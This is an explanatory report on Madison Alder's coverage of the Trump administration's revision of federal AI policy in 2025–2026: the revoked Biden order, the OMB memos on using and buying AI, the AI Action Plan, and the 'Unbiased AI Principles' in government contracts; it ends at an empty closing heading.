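# Madison Alder's reporting on the Trump administration's reversal of federal AI policy

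## Alder's beat and the end of Biden's AI order (January 2025)

Madison Alder covers federal agencies' use of artificial intelligence and changes in federal contracting for FedScoop, a Washington trade news site about technology in the US federal government. She previously worked at Bloomberg Law, where she covered the federal judiciary, health policy and employee benefits. From January 2025 she followed the Trump administration as it withdrew President Biden's executive order on AI, rewrote the rules on how agencies use and buy AI, and published a national AI plan. Most of those rules concern the government's own AI, including what an agency must check before it uses software to help decide who receives a benefit or who may cross the border.

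### Orders and memos

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. A president can use one to tell agencies how to use their existing powers, or to exercise powers that Congress has given the presidency. A later president can revoke it with a signature. Memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, rank below executive orders. OMB's director addresses them to agency heads, who must follow them, but they create no rights or duties for anyone outside the government.

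When a president rescinds an order, the memos that OMB wrote under it stay in force until OMB withdraws or replaces them, and they may also have another legal basis. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), OMB's memo M-24-10, relied on Biden's order and on two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. Biden had left independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, out of his order, but Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, covered them in the memo because both acts defined "agency" more broadly. She cited the 2020 act for agencies' public compliance plans but only the order for the new post of chief AI officer, so the plans had firmer legal support. OMB cited the same two acts when it replaced M-24-10 in April 2025.

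### The Biden framework

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, counted over 100 requirements for agencies in the order.

A small part of the order applied to private companies. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to have the Commerce Department collect reports from firms building or planning to build "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by making it much easier for a non-expert to produce a biological weapon. The firms had to report "on an ongoing basis" about their training runs and plans, who held the model weights (the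 numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the model learned mainly from biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and total computing power.

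Biden gave OMB 150 days to write guidance for agencies, and Young signed it, as M-24-10, on the last day, 28 March 2024. Each agency then had 60 days to name a chief AI officer, the official responsible for its use of AI.

Young also defined two kinds of AI that needed extra safeguards. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a particular person or organization that had a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Each category had a long list of uses that were presumed to qualify. The rights list included face matching by police, immigration risk assessments and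 the screening of job applicants. The safety list included the control of dams and nuclear reactors, and both lists included medical diagnosis. A chief AI officer could overrule the presumption only by documenting a risk assessment and reporting to OMB within 30 days.

For either kind, agencies had to complete an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and have someone who hadn't helped develop it review the results. After launch, they had to monitor the system and train the people who operated it. For rights-impacting AI, agencies also had to look for and correct discrimination, consult affected communities, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and, where practical, offer an appeal to a human and a way to opt out.

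Agencies had to stop using any AI that did not meet the required safeguards by 1 December 2024, unless they had an extension or a waiver. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year for a use that could not feasibly comply in time, and a chief AI officer could waive a particular safeguard that would increase the risks or unacceptably impede critical operations.

A separate memo on purchasing followed six months later. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18; Young, 2024) required agencies to identify every contract behind their rights- and safety-impacting AI by 1 November 2024 and bring those contracts into compliance by 1 December. Agencies also had to write contracts that specified who owned the data and the models, and to avoid lock-in, where an agency depends so heavily on one vendor that it cannot easily switch. For all other AI contracts,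 the memo applied only to solicitations and renewals from late March 2025, 180 days after its date of 24 September 2024.

### The inventories

Much of what the public knows about federal AI comes from the AI use case inventories, the lists of AI uses that most civilian agencies must publish each year. Trump first ordered them in Executive Order 13960 of 3 December 2020, about seven weeks before his first term ended. Alder reported in FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* that agencies started publishing them under Biden and that Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022. The inventories were meant to improve transparency, help agencies coordinate and inform policy, but in her account they took a few years to become useful because the early ones were inconsistent, late and sometimes wrong.

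The GAO's findings on the early inventories agree with Alder's. In December 2023 it found that agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, with some entries incomplete or inaccurate. The White House's consolidated list for 2023 had 710. Alder noted that one reason for the problems was that agencies were unsure what to include, such as whether research projects counted. Some of the growth from year to year therefore reflects better reporting rather than more use of AI.

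The 2024 federal AI inventory was the first to mark which uses were rights- or safety-impacting. In FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024), Alder reported 1,757 uses at 37 agencies, including 227 marked as rights- or safety-impacting. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 145 of those. Late submissions brought the final total to 2,133 uses at 41 agencies, with roughly 16% in those categories. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not list their uses individually, and the count includes projects that are still in development or have been retired.

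Alder also wrote that uses without the required safeguards had to halt by 1 December. Her article does not mention the extensions, which turned out to matter more than the deadline. The federal CIO Council, the body of agencies' chief information officers, reported in its *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* that 206 of the 227 uses had received one. By mid-December, agencies had nonetheless finished impact assessments for more than 80% of the riskier uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%, according to the council's *AI in Action*. When Trump took office, most of the government's riskiest AI was still operating under extensions, some of which ran until the following December.

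### 20 January 2025

Within hours of his inauguration, Trump revoked Biden's AI order as part of a bulk cancellation in Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* later gave the total for that order as 78 Biden orders and memoranda.

Alder covered the news that day in FedScoop's *Trump rescinds Biden AI order, creates DOGE, orders in-person work* (2025). The article also covers orders calling federal employees back to the office and creating the Department of Government Efficiency, and it gives AI only a few sentences. Alder credited Biden's order with prompting OMB memos on managing AI uses, on buying AI and on AI in national security. She also credited it with the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power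 and data for researchers, which had bipartisan support. She was slightly off about the national security document, which was a separate memorandum that the Biden administration issued in October 2024. OMB's M-24-10 expressly excludes national security systems.

Alder reported that Republican critics thought the order would hinder development and disliked a portion that relied on the Defense Production Act. The party's platform had called the order "dangerous". She quoted no individual critic, and the objections were not always specific. In an Associated Press story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*, Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the AI company Scale and a guest at the inauguration, called the order too long but declined to name anything harmful in it. He strongly agreed with parts of it.

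Alder's article leaves open whether the OMB memos, and with them the chief AI officers and the safeguards, remained in effect. The new administration did not answer the Associated Press's questions about the repeal, and the law firm Wiley wrote in *Trump Administration Issues New AI Executive Order* (2025) that "big questions" remained about agencies' work under the old order, including OMB's guidance. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former Biden White House official, had already warned about the OMB memo: "If it is taken down, we will have no protections at all." The remark, which reappeared in Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden's AI executive order* (2025), rightly focuses on the memo but overstates the risk, since Young had added the safeguards on top of existing privacy and civil rights law.

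### Executive Order 14179

Three days later, on 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The two-page order opens with the aim of AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It keeps the statutory definition of AI that Biden had used.

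The instructions are in sections 4 and 5. Trump gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to submit an action plan for reaching that goal. He told the same three officials to immediately review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might hinder the new policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and to grant every available exemption if they could not finish immediately. OMB had 60 days, until 24 March, to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18 "as necessary" to fit the new policy.

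That last instruction settles what Alder's article had left open. Trump would have had no reason to order a revision of memos that had lapsed on 20 January. How much OMB would change was another matter, and "as necessary" left it plenty of room. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, published the next day, the think tank's analysts expected any real shift in how agencies adopt AI, small or large, to come through those two memos. (They also described the review of Biden-era actions as lasting 180 days. In the order that limit belongs to the action plan, and the review has no end date.)

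The analysts thought the repeal itself had changed little, because agencies had essentially finished the tasks Biden set them. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, made the same argument to the Associated Press. Agencies had written their reports and anyone could use the recommendations, so "the executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded." Givens also said that Biden had built on themes from Trump's first term, and the history of the inventories supports this.

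This is persuasive for the studies and one-off tasks, but not for the developers' reporting duty, which was still in effect until Trump revoked the order. Biden had asked for reports on an ongoing basis, so that work had no end date. Unlike the memos, the reporting duty also had no statute requiring it to continue. The two AI statutes behind M-24-10 deal with the government's own AI, and the Defense Production Act gives a president powers without obliging anyone to use them on AI companies. Alder had mentioned the act as a Republican grievance without explaining what Biden had used it for, so her readers could not have known that the reporting duty was the part that ended that day. It is hard to judge what the government lost, because the reports were confidential and the Associated Press noted that little was known publicly about how the exchanges had worked.

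Agencies also had much unfinished work, but the rescission alone did not stop it. They were still bringing hundreds of riskier AI uses into line with the safeguards in M-24-10. Most of M-24-18 had not yet taken effect. Its rules for ordinary AI contracts were due to start on 23 March 2025, one day before Trump's deadline for OMB to revise them.

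## The replacement memos on using and buying AI (April 2025)

OMB's two replacement memos are dated 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline of 24 March. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025), or M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 on using AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), or M-25-22, replaced M-24-18 on buying it. Russell Vought, Trump's OMB director, signed M-25-22.

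Alder covered both memos in FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government*. Her main finding, given in the line under the headline, is that "much appears similar". She mentions an Energy Department release from "Thursday", which was 3 April, so the article ran between that day and the following Wednesday. The exact day is hard to determine because accounts differ on when the public first saw the memos. The law firm Wiley gave 3 April in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025), while GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation* gives Friday, 4 April. According to DLA Piper's *White House releases guidance for AI acquisition and use in government* (2025), agencies received the memos on 3 April and the public received them on 7 April.

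### What OMB kept

Alder reported that OMB had kept the chief AI officers and their council, the inventories, waivers, a special process for risky uses, and the duty to stop uses that don't comply. The four memos confirm all of this. They also show several cuts she did not report.

| Subject | Biden memos (2024) | Trump memos (2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | One in each agency | One in each agency | Kept |
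| Chief AI officers' council | OMB leads it | OMB chairs it; ends after five years unless OMB extends it | Kept |
| Inventories | Yearly list, plus totals for uses left off it | Yearly list only | Kept, without the totals |
| Risk categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact | Changed |
| When the list of presumed uses applies | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI is a principal basis for the decision | Changed (narrower) |
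| Ruling out a listed use | Chief AI officer only; report to OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate agency official"; OMB sees it on request | Changed (looser) |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer grants them and tells OMB within 30 days | Same | Kept |
| Stopping non-compliant uses | By 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | By 3 April 2026 | Kept, with a later date |
| Pilot programs | No general exemption | Exempt if they meet four conditions | Added |
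| Checks for disparities between demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate requirement | Dropped |
| Notice of adverse AI decisions; opt-outs | Required for rights-impacting AI, with exceptions | No requirement | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal | Rights-impacting AI | All high-impact AI, "when appropriate" | Changed (wider) |
| Protection against vendor lock-in | Contract terms | Contract terms | Kept |
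| Vendors' reports of serious AI incidents | Within 72 hours, where practicable | No such term | Dropped |
| Special contract terms for generative AI and biometrics | Detailed | None; OMB promises "playbooks" | Dropped |
| American-made AI | No preference | Policy of maximizing its use | Added |
| Repository of procurement tools | Suggested, no deadline | Due within 200 days | Changed (firmer) |

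The replacement memos gave the chief AI officer post a stronger basis. It had rested only on Biden's revoked order. OMB based it instead on two of Trump's own orders, from 2020 and January 2025, and gave agencies 60 days to "retain or designate" an officer. Most agencies had little to do. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) counted at least 57 that had already named an officer by July 2024.

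The role of agencies' chief AI officers shifted toward promoting AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* calls them "change agents and AI advocates", and OMB removed the instruction to promote equity. The officers still have to oversee their agencies' compliance with the risk rules.

### How a use becomes high-impact

Alder described high-impact AI with a phrase from OMB's introduction, uses that "could have significant impacts when deployed". The working definition, in the memo's appendix, is narrower. A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six things:

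- a person's or organization's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and similar programs
- their access to critical government services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

An agency therefore has to ask how much the decision depends on the AI and how much the decision matters. Young had already raised the first question by including "a principal basis" in both of her definitions. OMB did not explain the phrase in either memo and left agencies to work it out, as OPM, the government's personnel office, later did for recruitment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*.

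The article "a" matters because a decision can have several principal bases, so an AI score can count even when an official also weighs other evidence. Vought confused the point in a footnote to the purchasing memo by describing high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a decision, which allows for only one. He was claiming to repeat the definition in M-25-21, so the wording there should prevail, but a contracting officer who read only the purchasing memo would apply a stricter test and classify fewer systems as high-impact.

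OMB wrote that a use of AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so a use can fall into that category even if a human makes the final decision.

The memo then lists 15 categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact. Young's two lists had 28 entries in total, but much of the reduction comes from merging. Alder noted that critical infrastructure, medical devices and biometric identification remained. She correctly reported that two Biden-era examples were missing: protecting the integrity of elections, and copying a person's voice or likeness without consent. Several others she didn't name are also gone, including software that detects emotions or deception, monitors students, screens tenants, recommends who should have custody of a child, or controls industrial emissions.

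Removing these uses from the list does not exempt them, because OMB says that the list is incomplete and that the definition decides what is covered. An election system could still qualify as critical infrastructure, and a custody tool could qualify on civil rights grounds. Under Young's memo, a custody tool was presumed to be covered unless the agency argued otherwise, whereas now the agency has to work out whether the tool meets the definition. Emissions software is harder to bring under the definition because OMB also removed the environment from it.

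A less visible change, which neither Alder nor Brookings mentioned, affects every use on the list. Young's presumption applied to any AI that an agency used to "control or significantly influence" a listed decision, while the replacement memo's applies only if the AI "serves as a principal basis" for one. An agency must therefore settle the hardest part of the definition, whether the AI is a principal basis, before it can use the list, which now does little more than identify certain kinds of decision as important.

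An agency can still conclude that a listed use does not meet the definition. Under Young's memo, only the chief AI officer could make this decision, and the officer needed a risk assessment and could not delegate the decision. Now "an appropriate agency official" can make it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can reverse the finding at any time and must give it to OMB on request. Agencies still have to publish a summary of each finding, with the reasons, unless law or policy prevents it.

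### What high-impact AI must do

OMB set seven minimum risk management practices for high-impact AI. Agencies must:

1. test the system before deployment
2. complete an impact assessment
3. monitor the system for harm once it is running
4. train the people who operate it
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
6. give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
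7. let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate

Many of the memo's requirements fall under the impact assessment, which covers the system's purpose, its data, its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs and savings, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system has to review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Young had made the independent review a separate step and had told agencies not to use AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. The replacement memo omits that last instruction.

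OMB gives discrimination much less attention than before. Young required agencies to measure whether rights-impacting AI worked worse for some demographic groups and to stop using it for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. OMB now asks agencies to record what their data contains about protected groups, to describe how they would deal with effects such as unlawful discrimination, and to watch for violations of civil rights law. An agency could do all of that without comparing error rates across groups.

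The replacement memo kept the waiver provision almost word for word. In both the old and new versions, the agency's own chief AI officer grants the waiver and reports it to OMB afterwards. Alder wrote that agencies could "apply for a waiver", which makes it sound as though OMB decides.

The exemption for pilots is new. A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. OMB set no maximum length or number of users.

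Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact uses followed the practices, and had to "safely discontinue" any that did not. Alder compared this with the old deadline of December 2024, 16 months earlier. Most of the riskier uses already had extensions, the longest until December 2025, so the new deadline gave them less than 16 more months, and in some cases only four. OMB offered no extensions this time.

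### A worked example

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to score how likely each claim is to be valid. The software ranks the claims, and a human reviewer decides each one.

If the reviewer rejects low-scoring claims after a glance, the score is a principal basis for the decision and both memos apply in full. If the software only orders the queue and every claim gets the same careful reading, the tool probably falls outside both, unless the wait does serious harm. The memos differ on the many cases in between, where the reviewer reads every file but sees the score first and gives it some weight.

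Young's rights list included eligibility for benefits. A score that regularly swayed reviewers would significantly influence the outcome, so the presumption applied. To overcome it, the chief AI officer would have had to assess this system, find that the score was not a principal basis for decisions, and tell OMB within 30 days.

Benefit claims are also on OMB's list, but the agency first has to decide whether the score is a principal basis for deciding the claim. The official running the program could say that reviewers rely on the file and treat the score as one input among many. That official might not even have to notify the chief AI officer, because that duty covers listed uses, and a tool that isn't a principal basis arguably isn't a listed use. A cautious agency would still record its determination.

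Under the old rules, an agency had to tell a claimant who lost a benefit because of the score that AI had played a part, and the claimant could ask for a human alternative where practicable. The new rules let the claimant appeal but do not require the agency to mention the score.

### Buying AI

Alder reported that Vought had kept the old purchasing memo's emphasis on competition, tracking performance and risk, and involving different kinds of officials in purchases. She identified two additions.

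First, Vought made it US policy "to buy American" and to maximize the use of AI that is "developed and produced in the United States", as far as the law allows. He did not say what counts as American-made when a company trains a model in one country with chips and data from others. As written, the policy is closer to a statement of intent than a rule, because it doesn't give American bidders a price advantage or require agencies to justify a foreign purchase.

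The second is the repository. Young had said that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, "should explore" ways of sharing procurement tools, such as a website. Vought gave GSA 200 days, until 20 October 2025, to build an online repository with sample contract clauses and the prices that agencies had negotiated. It is unclear whether GSA did so. Vought limited access to executive-branch agencies, so the lack of a public website doesn't mean that GSA failed to build it. He also gave GSA 100 days to plan purchasing guides that the public could read.

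Alder did not report that, for nearly six months, neither memo governed new AI contracts. Young's rules for ordinary AI contracts had taken effect on 23 March, and Vought rescinded them eleven days later, but his own rules cover only solicitations and renewals from 30 September 2025. Contractors seem to have worried more about the later deadlines. FEDmanager's *New White House AI Guidance Focuses on American Products, Reviewing Risk* reports that they supported the memo but were concerned that many of its deadlines fell in the 2026 fiscal year.

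Some changes involve only a few words. Young said contracts must not stop agencies from disclosing test results, but Vought protected only "internally disclosing" them, which lets a vendor insist that they be kept from the public. Young advised officials to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features, and Vought told agencies to consider requiring it.

### A break or a continuation

The White House said the memos "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction" and that it was abandoning the "risk-averse approach" of the Biden years. In a White House press release (2025), Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes."

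Brookings, the Washington think tank, came to the opposite view on 8 May. It found the continuity "more striking than the change" and argued that OMB had chosen to reinforce Biden's structure rather than dismantle it. Brookings got some details wrong. It dated the memos 15 April, a week after law firms had published analyses of them. Its two other errors understate the continuity. It treated the public disclosure of waivers as new, though Young had already required it. It also presented the ban on training commercial models with an agency's non-public data as a departure from Biden's memo, though Young had recommended the same ban and Vought made it somewhat firmer.

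But Brookings also wrote that the new safeguards were in line with the old ones, without mentioning the loss of notices, opt-outs and checks for disparities. That loss is the strongest evidence for the White House's reading, along with the exemption for pilots and an instruction that officials at "the lowest appropriate level" should be able to accept risk. Brookings and Alder were right about the institutions, but the White House had a better case than either allowed, though it rests on appendix wording that the White House's fact sheet barely mentioned.

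Much of what Biden had built could also survive because OMB could describe it as Trump's. Alder pointed out that OMB's three priorities of innovation, governance and public trust matched an order from Trump's first term, and IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* traces the memos to another order, from 2019. Alder saw a similar pattern in the Energy Department's announcement that week of 16 possible sites for AI data centers on federal land. The announcement resembled a policy from Biden's last days in office, and Trump had so far left Biden's order on the subject in place.

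Perkins Coie's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* raised a different concern, that the focus on high-impact systems could obscure uses that fall just short of the threshold but still carry legal or operational risk. The inventories reduce that problem because they cover uses of every kind, but the safeguards don't apply to a listed use that an agency has decided is not high-impact.

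### Would agencies follow the rules?

Alder's article included one outside critic, Quinn Anex-Ries, a senior policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology. He found it "encouraging" that the guidance told agencies to address the risks of AI, and agreed that "on paper" it kept the core requirements. But he wrote that it "remains to be seen how faithfully" agencies would carry it out. Alder also reported that he worried the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which reportedly planned to use AI, might not follow the framework. She asked OMB how the memos would apply to DOGE, and a spokeswoman did not immediately respond.

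On paper, the new rules applied to DOGE. OMB used the same legal definition of "agency" as Young, who had noted that it includes the Executive Office of the President, where Trump had placed DOGE. The memo also covers AI that anyone uses "on behalf of" an agency, which would include DOGE staff working inside a department.

Anex-Ries's doubt was therefore about enforcement, and the memos do little to resolve it. Brookings noted that they bind vendors only if agencies write the requirements into contracts or the government adds them to its purchasing regulations. Within government, chief AI officers and OMB are responsible for enforcing them. OMB also gave up one early warning, since agencies no longer had to send it their reasons for ruling out a listed use unless it asked.

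## The AI Action Plan and its executive orders (July 2025)

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, a day after the deadline in Executive Order 14179, and Trump signed three related executive orders later that day. Alder covered the plan and orders the same day in FedScoop's *Trump AI plan and orders aim to deregulate* (2025). The 28-page plan has three "pillars": accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international AI diplomacy and security. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told reporters that the plan contained over 90 actions, that a public request for ideas had drawn more than 10,000 responses, and that agencies could finish everything in six months to a year.

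Alder wrote that the plan centered on competition with China and other adversaries. She also identified two domestic themes, deregulation and policing what the administration defined as bias in AI. The White House wanted to ask businesses which federal rules were holding AI back, then revise or repeal those rules. It also wanted agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit that funding if the laws might make it less effective. Alder noted that the Senate had voted 99–1 that month to strike a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax bill.

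Alder did not mention the White House's reassurance that the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, which appears in AGORA's archive copy of the plan, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Less than five months later, Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, as GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reported.

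### Recommendations and duties

Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) explain in *President Trump's AI Action Plan* that the plan requires no specific action from agencies or companies and only offers "Recommended Policy Actions" for agencies to consider. Alder's wording mostly reflects this, but she wrote that the plan "directs" the Commerce Department to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework, when the plan only recommends doing so.

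The three orders, by contrast, bind agencies. One requires them to buy only AI models that meet two principles, truthfulness and neutrality. The second eases federal permitting for data centers and their energy supply. It also opens federal land to data centers, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*. The third creates a program to promote American AI abroad in complete packages, from hardware to applications.

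The three orders made only some of the plan's recommendations mandatory that day. The White House recommended that the government contract only with developers of "objective" models, and the first order directed agency heads to do so. None of the orders covered the plan's proposals for wider use of AI inside government.

### What the plan asked of agencies

The White House introduced those proposals by crediting OMB with "reducing onerous rules imposed by the Biden Administration", a bolder description of the April memos than Alder's "much appears similar". She reported four main recommendations:

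- Formalize the Chief AI Officer Council as the "primary venue" where agencies coordinate their adoption of AI.
- Create a talent exchange that quickly lends staff with AI skills to agencies that need them.
- Have GSA run an "AI procurement toolbox" from which any agency could choose among several models while complying with privacy and transparency laws.
- Require agencies to give every employee whose work could benefit access to frontier language models, the most capable available, along with training, "to the maximum extent practicable".

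Alder also mentioned a GSA program for passing AI tools between agencies. She left out a sixth White House proposal, a group of agencies that would test AI in services to the public.

GSA moved first on the toolbox, launching USAi in August 2025. Agencies can use the platform to try and compare models from different vendors at no cost before they buy. In a blog post late that year, GSA called such test drives "a central pillar" of the plan, an overstatement given that they are one part of one recommendation. The White House had also wanted agencies to be able to customize models and browse a catalog of other agencies' AI uses, but GSA's description of USAi includes neither. The work began before the plan. Alder reported in July that GSA already had an internal platform, GSAi, and was looking into connecting it with other agencies' technology.

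Access to chatbots spread quickly. Alder's April 2026 FedScoop article *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* cited Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, who said that in 2025 more than three quarters of "CFO Act agencies" had reported deploying at least one major chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, to at least 10,000 employees. CFO Act agencies are the 24 departments and large agencies that a 1990 law requires to have a chief financial officer. The figure is hard to take literally because several of these agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, employ far fewer than 10,000 people. It also measures only access, not how many employees use the tools or have had the training that the White House recommended.

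The Defense Department launched its own platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. GovCIO's *One Year Later* reported that it had more than 1.5 million users by June 2026. GovCIO also listed USAi, the export program and faster permitting among the plan's results, but did not mention the talent exchange or a new role for the Chief AI Officer Council. By then, Kratsios's year had ended, and the recommendations that agencies could meet by launching software had progressed the most.

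### Neutrality through contracts

Trump justified Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, with examples such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. He wrote that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate models in the private market but had a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

Agencies may buy only large language models (LLMs) built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from manipulating its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments, unless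 the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

Agencies enforce the principles by writing them into each contract. A vendor that breaches them gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the vendor doesn't, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor the cost of taking the system out of service. Trump told agencies to add the same terms to existing contracts where practicable.

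The exception for visible judgments greatly weakens the neutrality principle. A developer can build in a political judgment and still comply by disclosing it. Trump told OMB to let vendors do this by sharing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question). Alder's article does not mention this option. The truth-seeking principle has no such exception, although a model can give false answers without anyone intending it to. Trump addressed this only by telling OMB to "account for technical limitations".

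Alder reported that a senior official told reporters the White House expected GSA to write the contract language. The order does not include this expectation. It only requires OMB to consult GSA's head, along with other officials.

The Office of Management and Budget's guidance was due by 20 November 2025. Vought signed it three weeks late, on 11 December, as M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It repeats the two principles almost word for word but drops the phrase "such as DEI", although an official had told Alder that DEI was the "main" target.

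Vought turned the principles largely into a request for paperwork. For every LLM they buy, agencies must ask for:

- the acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, the system or its data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask about training, content filters, bias tests and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. Vought advised against demanding the model weights. He also told agencies to mark the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", which makes it easier to terminate a contract when a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

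The memo covers every solicitation after its date. Agencies should also amend existing contracts, where practicable, before extending them. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires after two years unless OMB renews it. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare, a legal site, that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. The first objection is hard to answer because most of the evidence comes from the company selling the model, and Vought set no test that a model must pass.

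### GSA's clause

GSA's first draft of a standard clause, published in March 2026, covered much more than bias. According to the law firm WSGR, contractors would have had to make "commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles and to license their systems to the government for "any lawful Government purpose", regardless of their own terms of service. GSA withdrew the license in June, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explained, and replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for models from American companies.

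K. Sophie Will, not Alder, covered the clause for FedScoop. The June draft still contained the bias principles, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) listed them among the tech industry's objections. GSA then cut most of the principles. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) described the final version on 1 October. That version drops the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" but keeps a softer form of truth-seeking by requiring contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make an LLM prioritize accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty.

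GSA also softened the penalty. Trump had wanted vendors to pay the cost of removing a non-compliant system, but GSA capped that liability at 25% of the affected order. However, the government can now suspend a model at any time and reserves the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content".

*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who greeted the cuts with "Hallelujah" and thought they reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually." Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, was less relieved. She did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and worried that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors over content they disliked. Her concern is reasonable, since GSA removed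 the detailed rule but kept a broad power to test for what the rule had prohibited.

GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that it can make before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October. GSA planned to add it on 6 November to the contracts that agencies across government use to buy commercial products, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

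Trump's order and OMB's memo did not change, so an agency that uses GSA's milder wording must still satisfy both. The Pentagon stayed closer to the original principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that on 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers templates for documenting and enforcing the principles in full, which they can adapt to each purchase. Some agencies may have met the March deadline with their own policies, but the standard terms from GSA and the Pentagon arrived about seven months after it.

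### Praise, criticism and continuity

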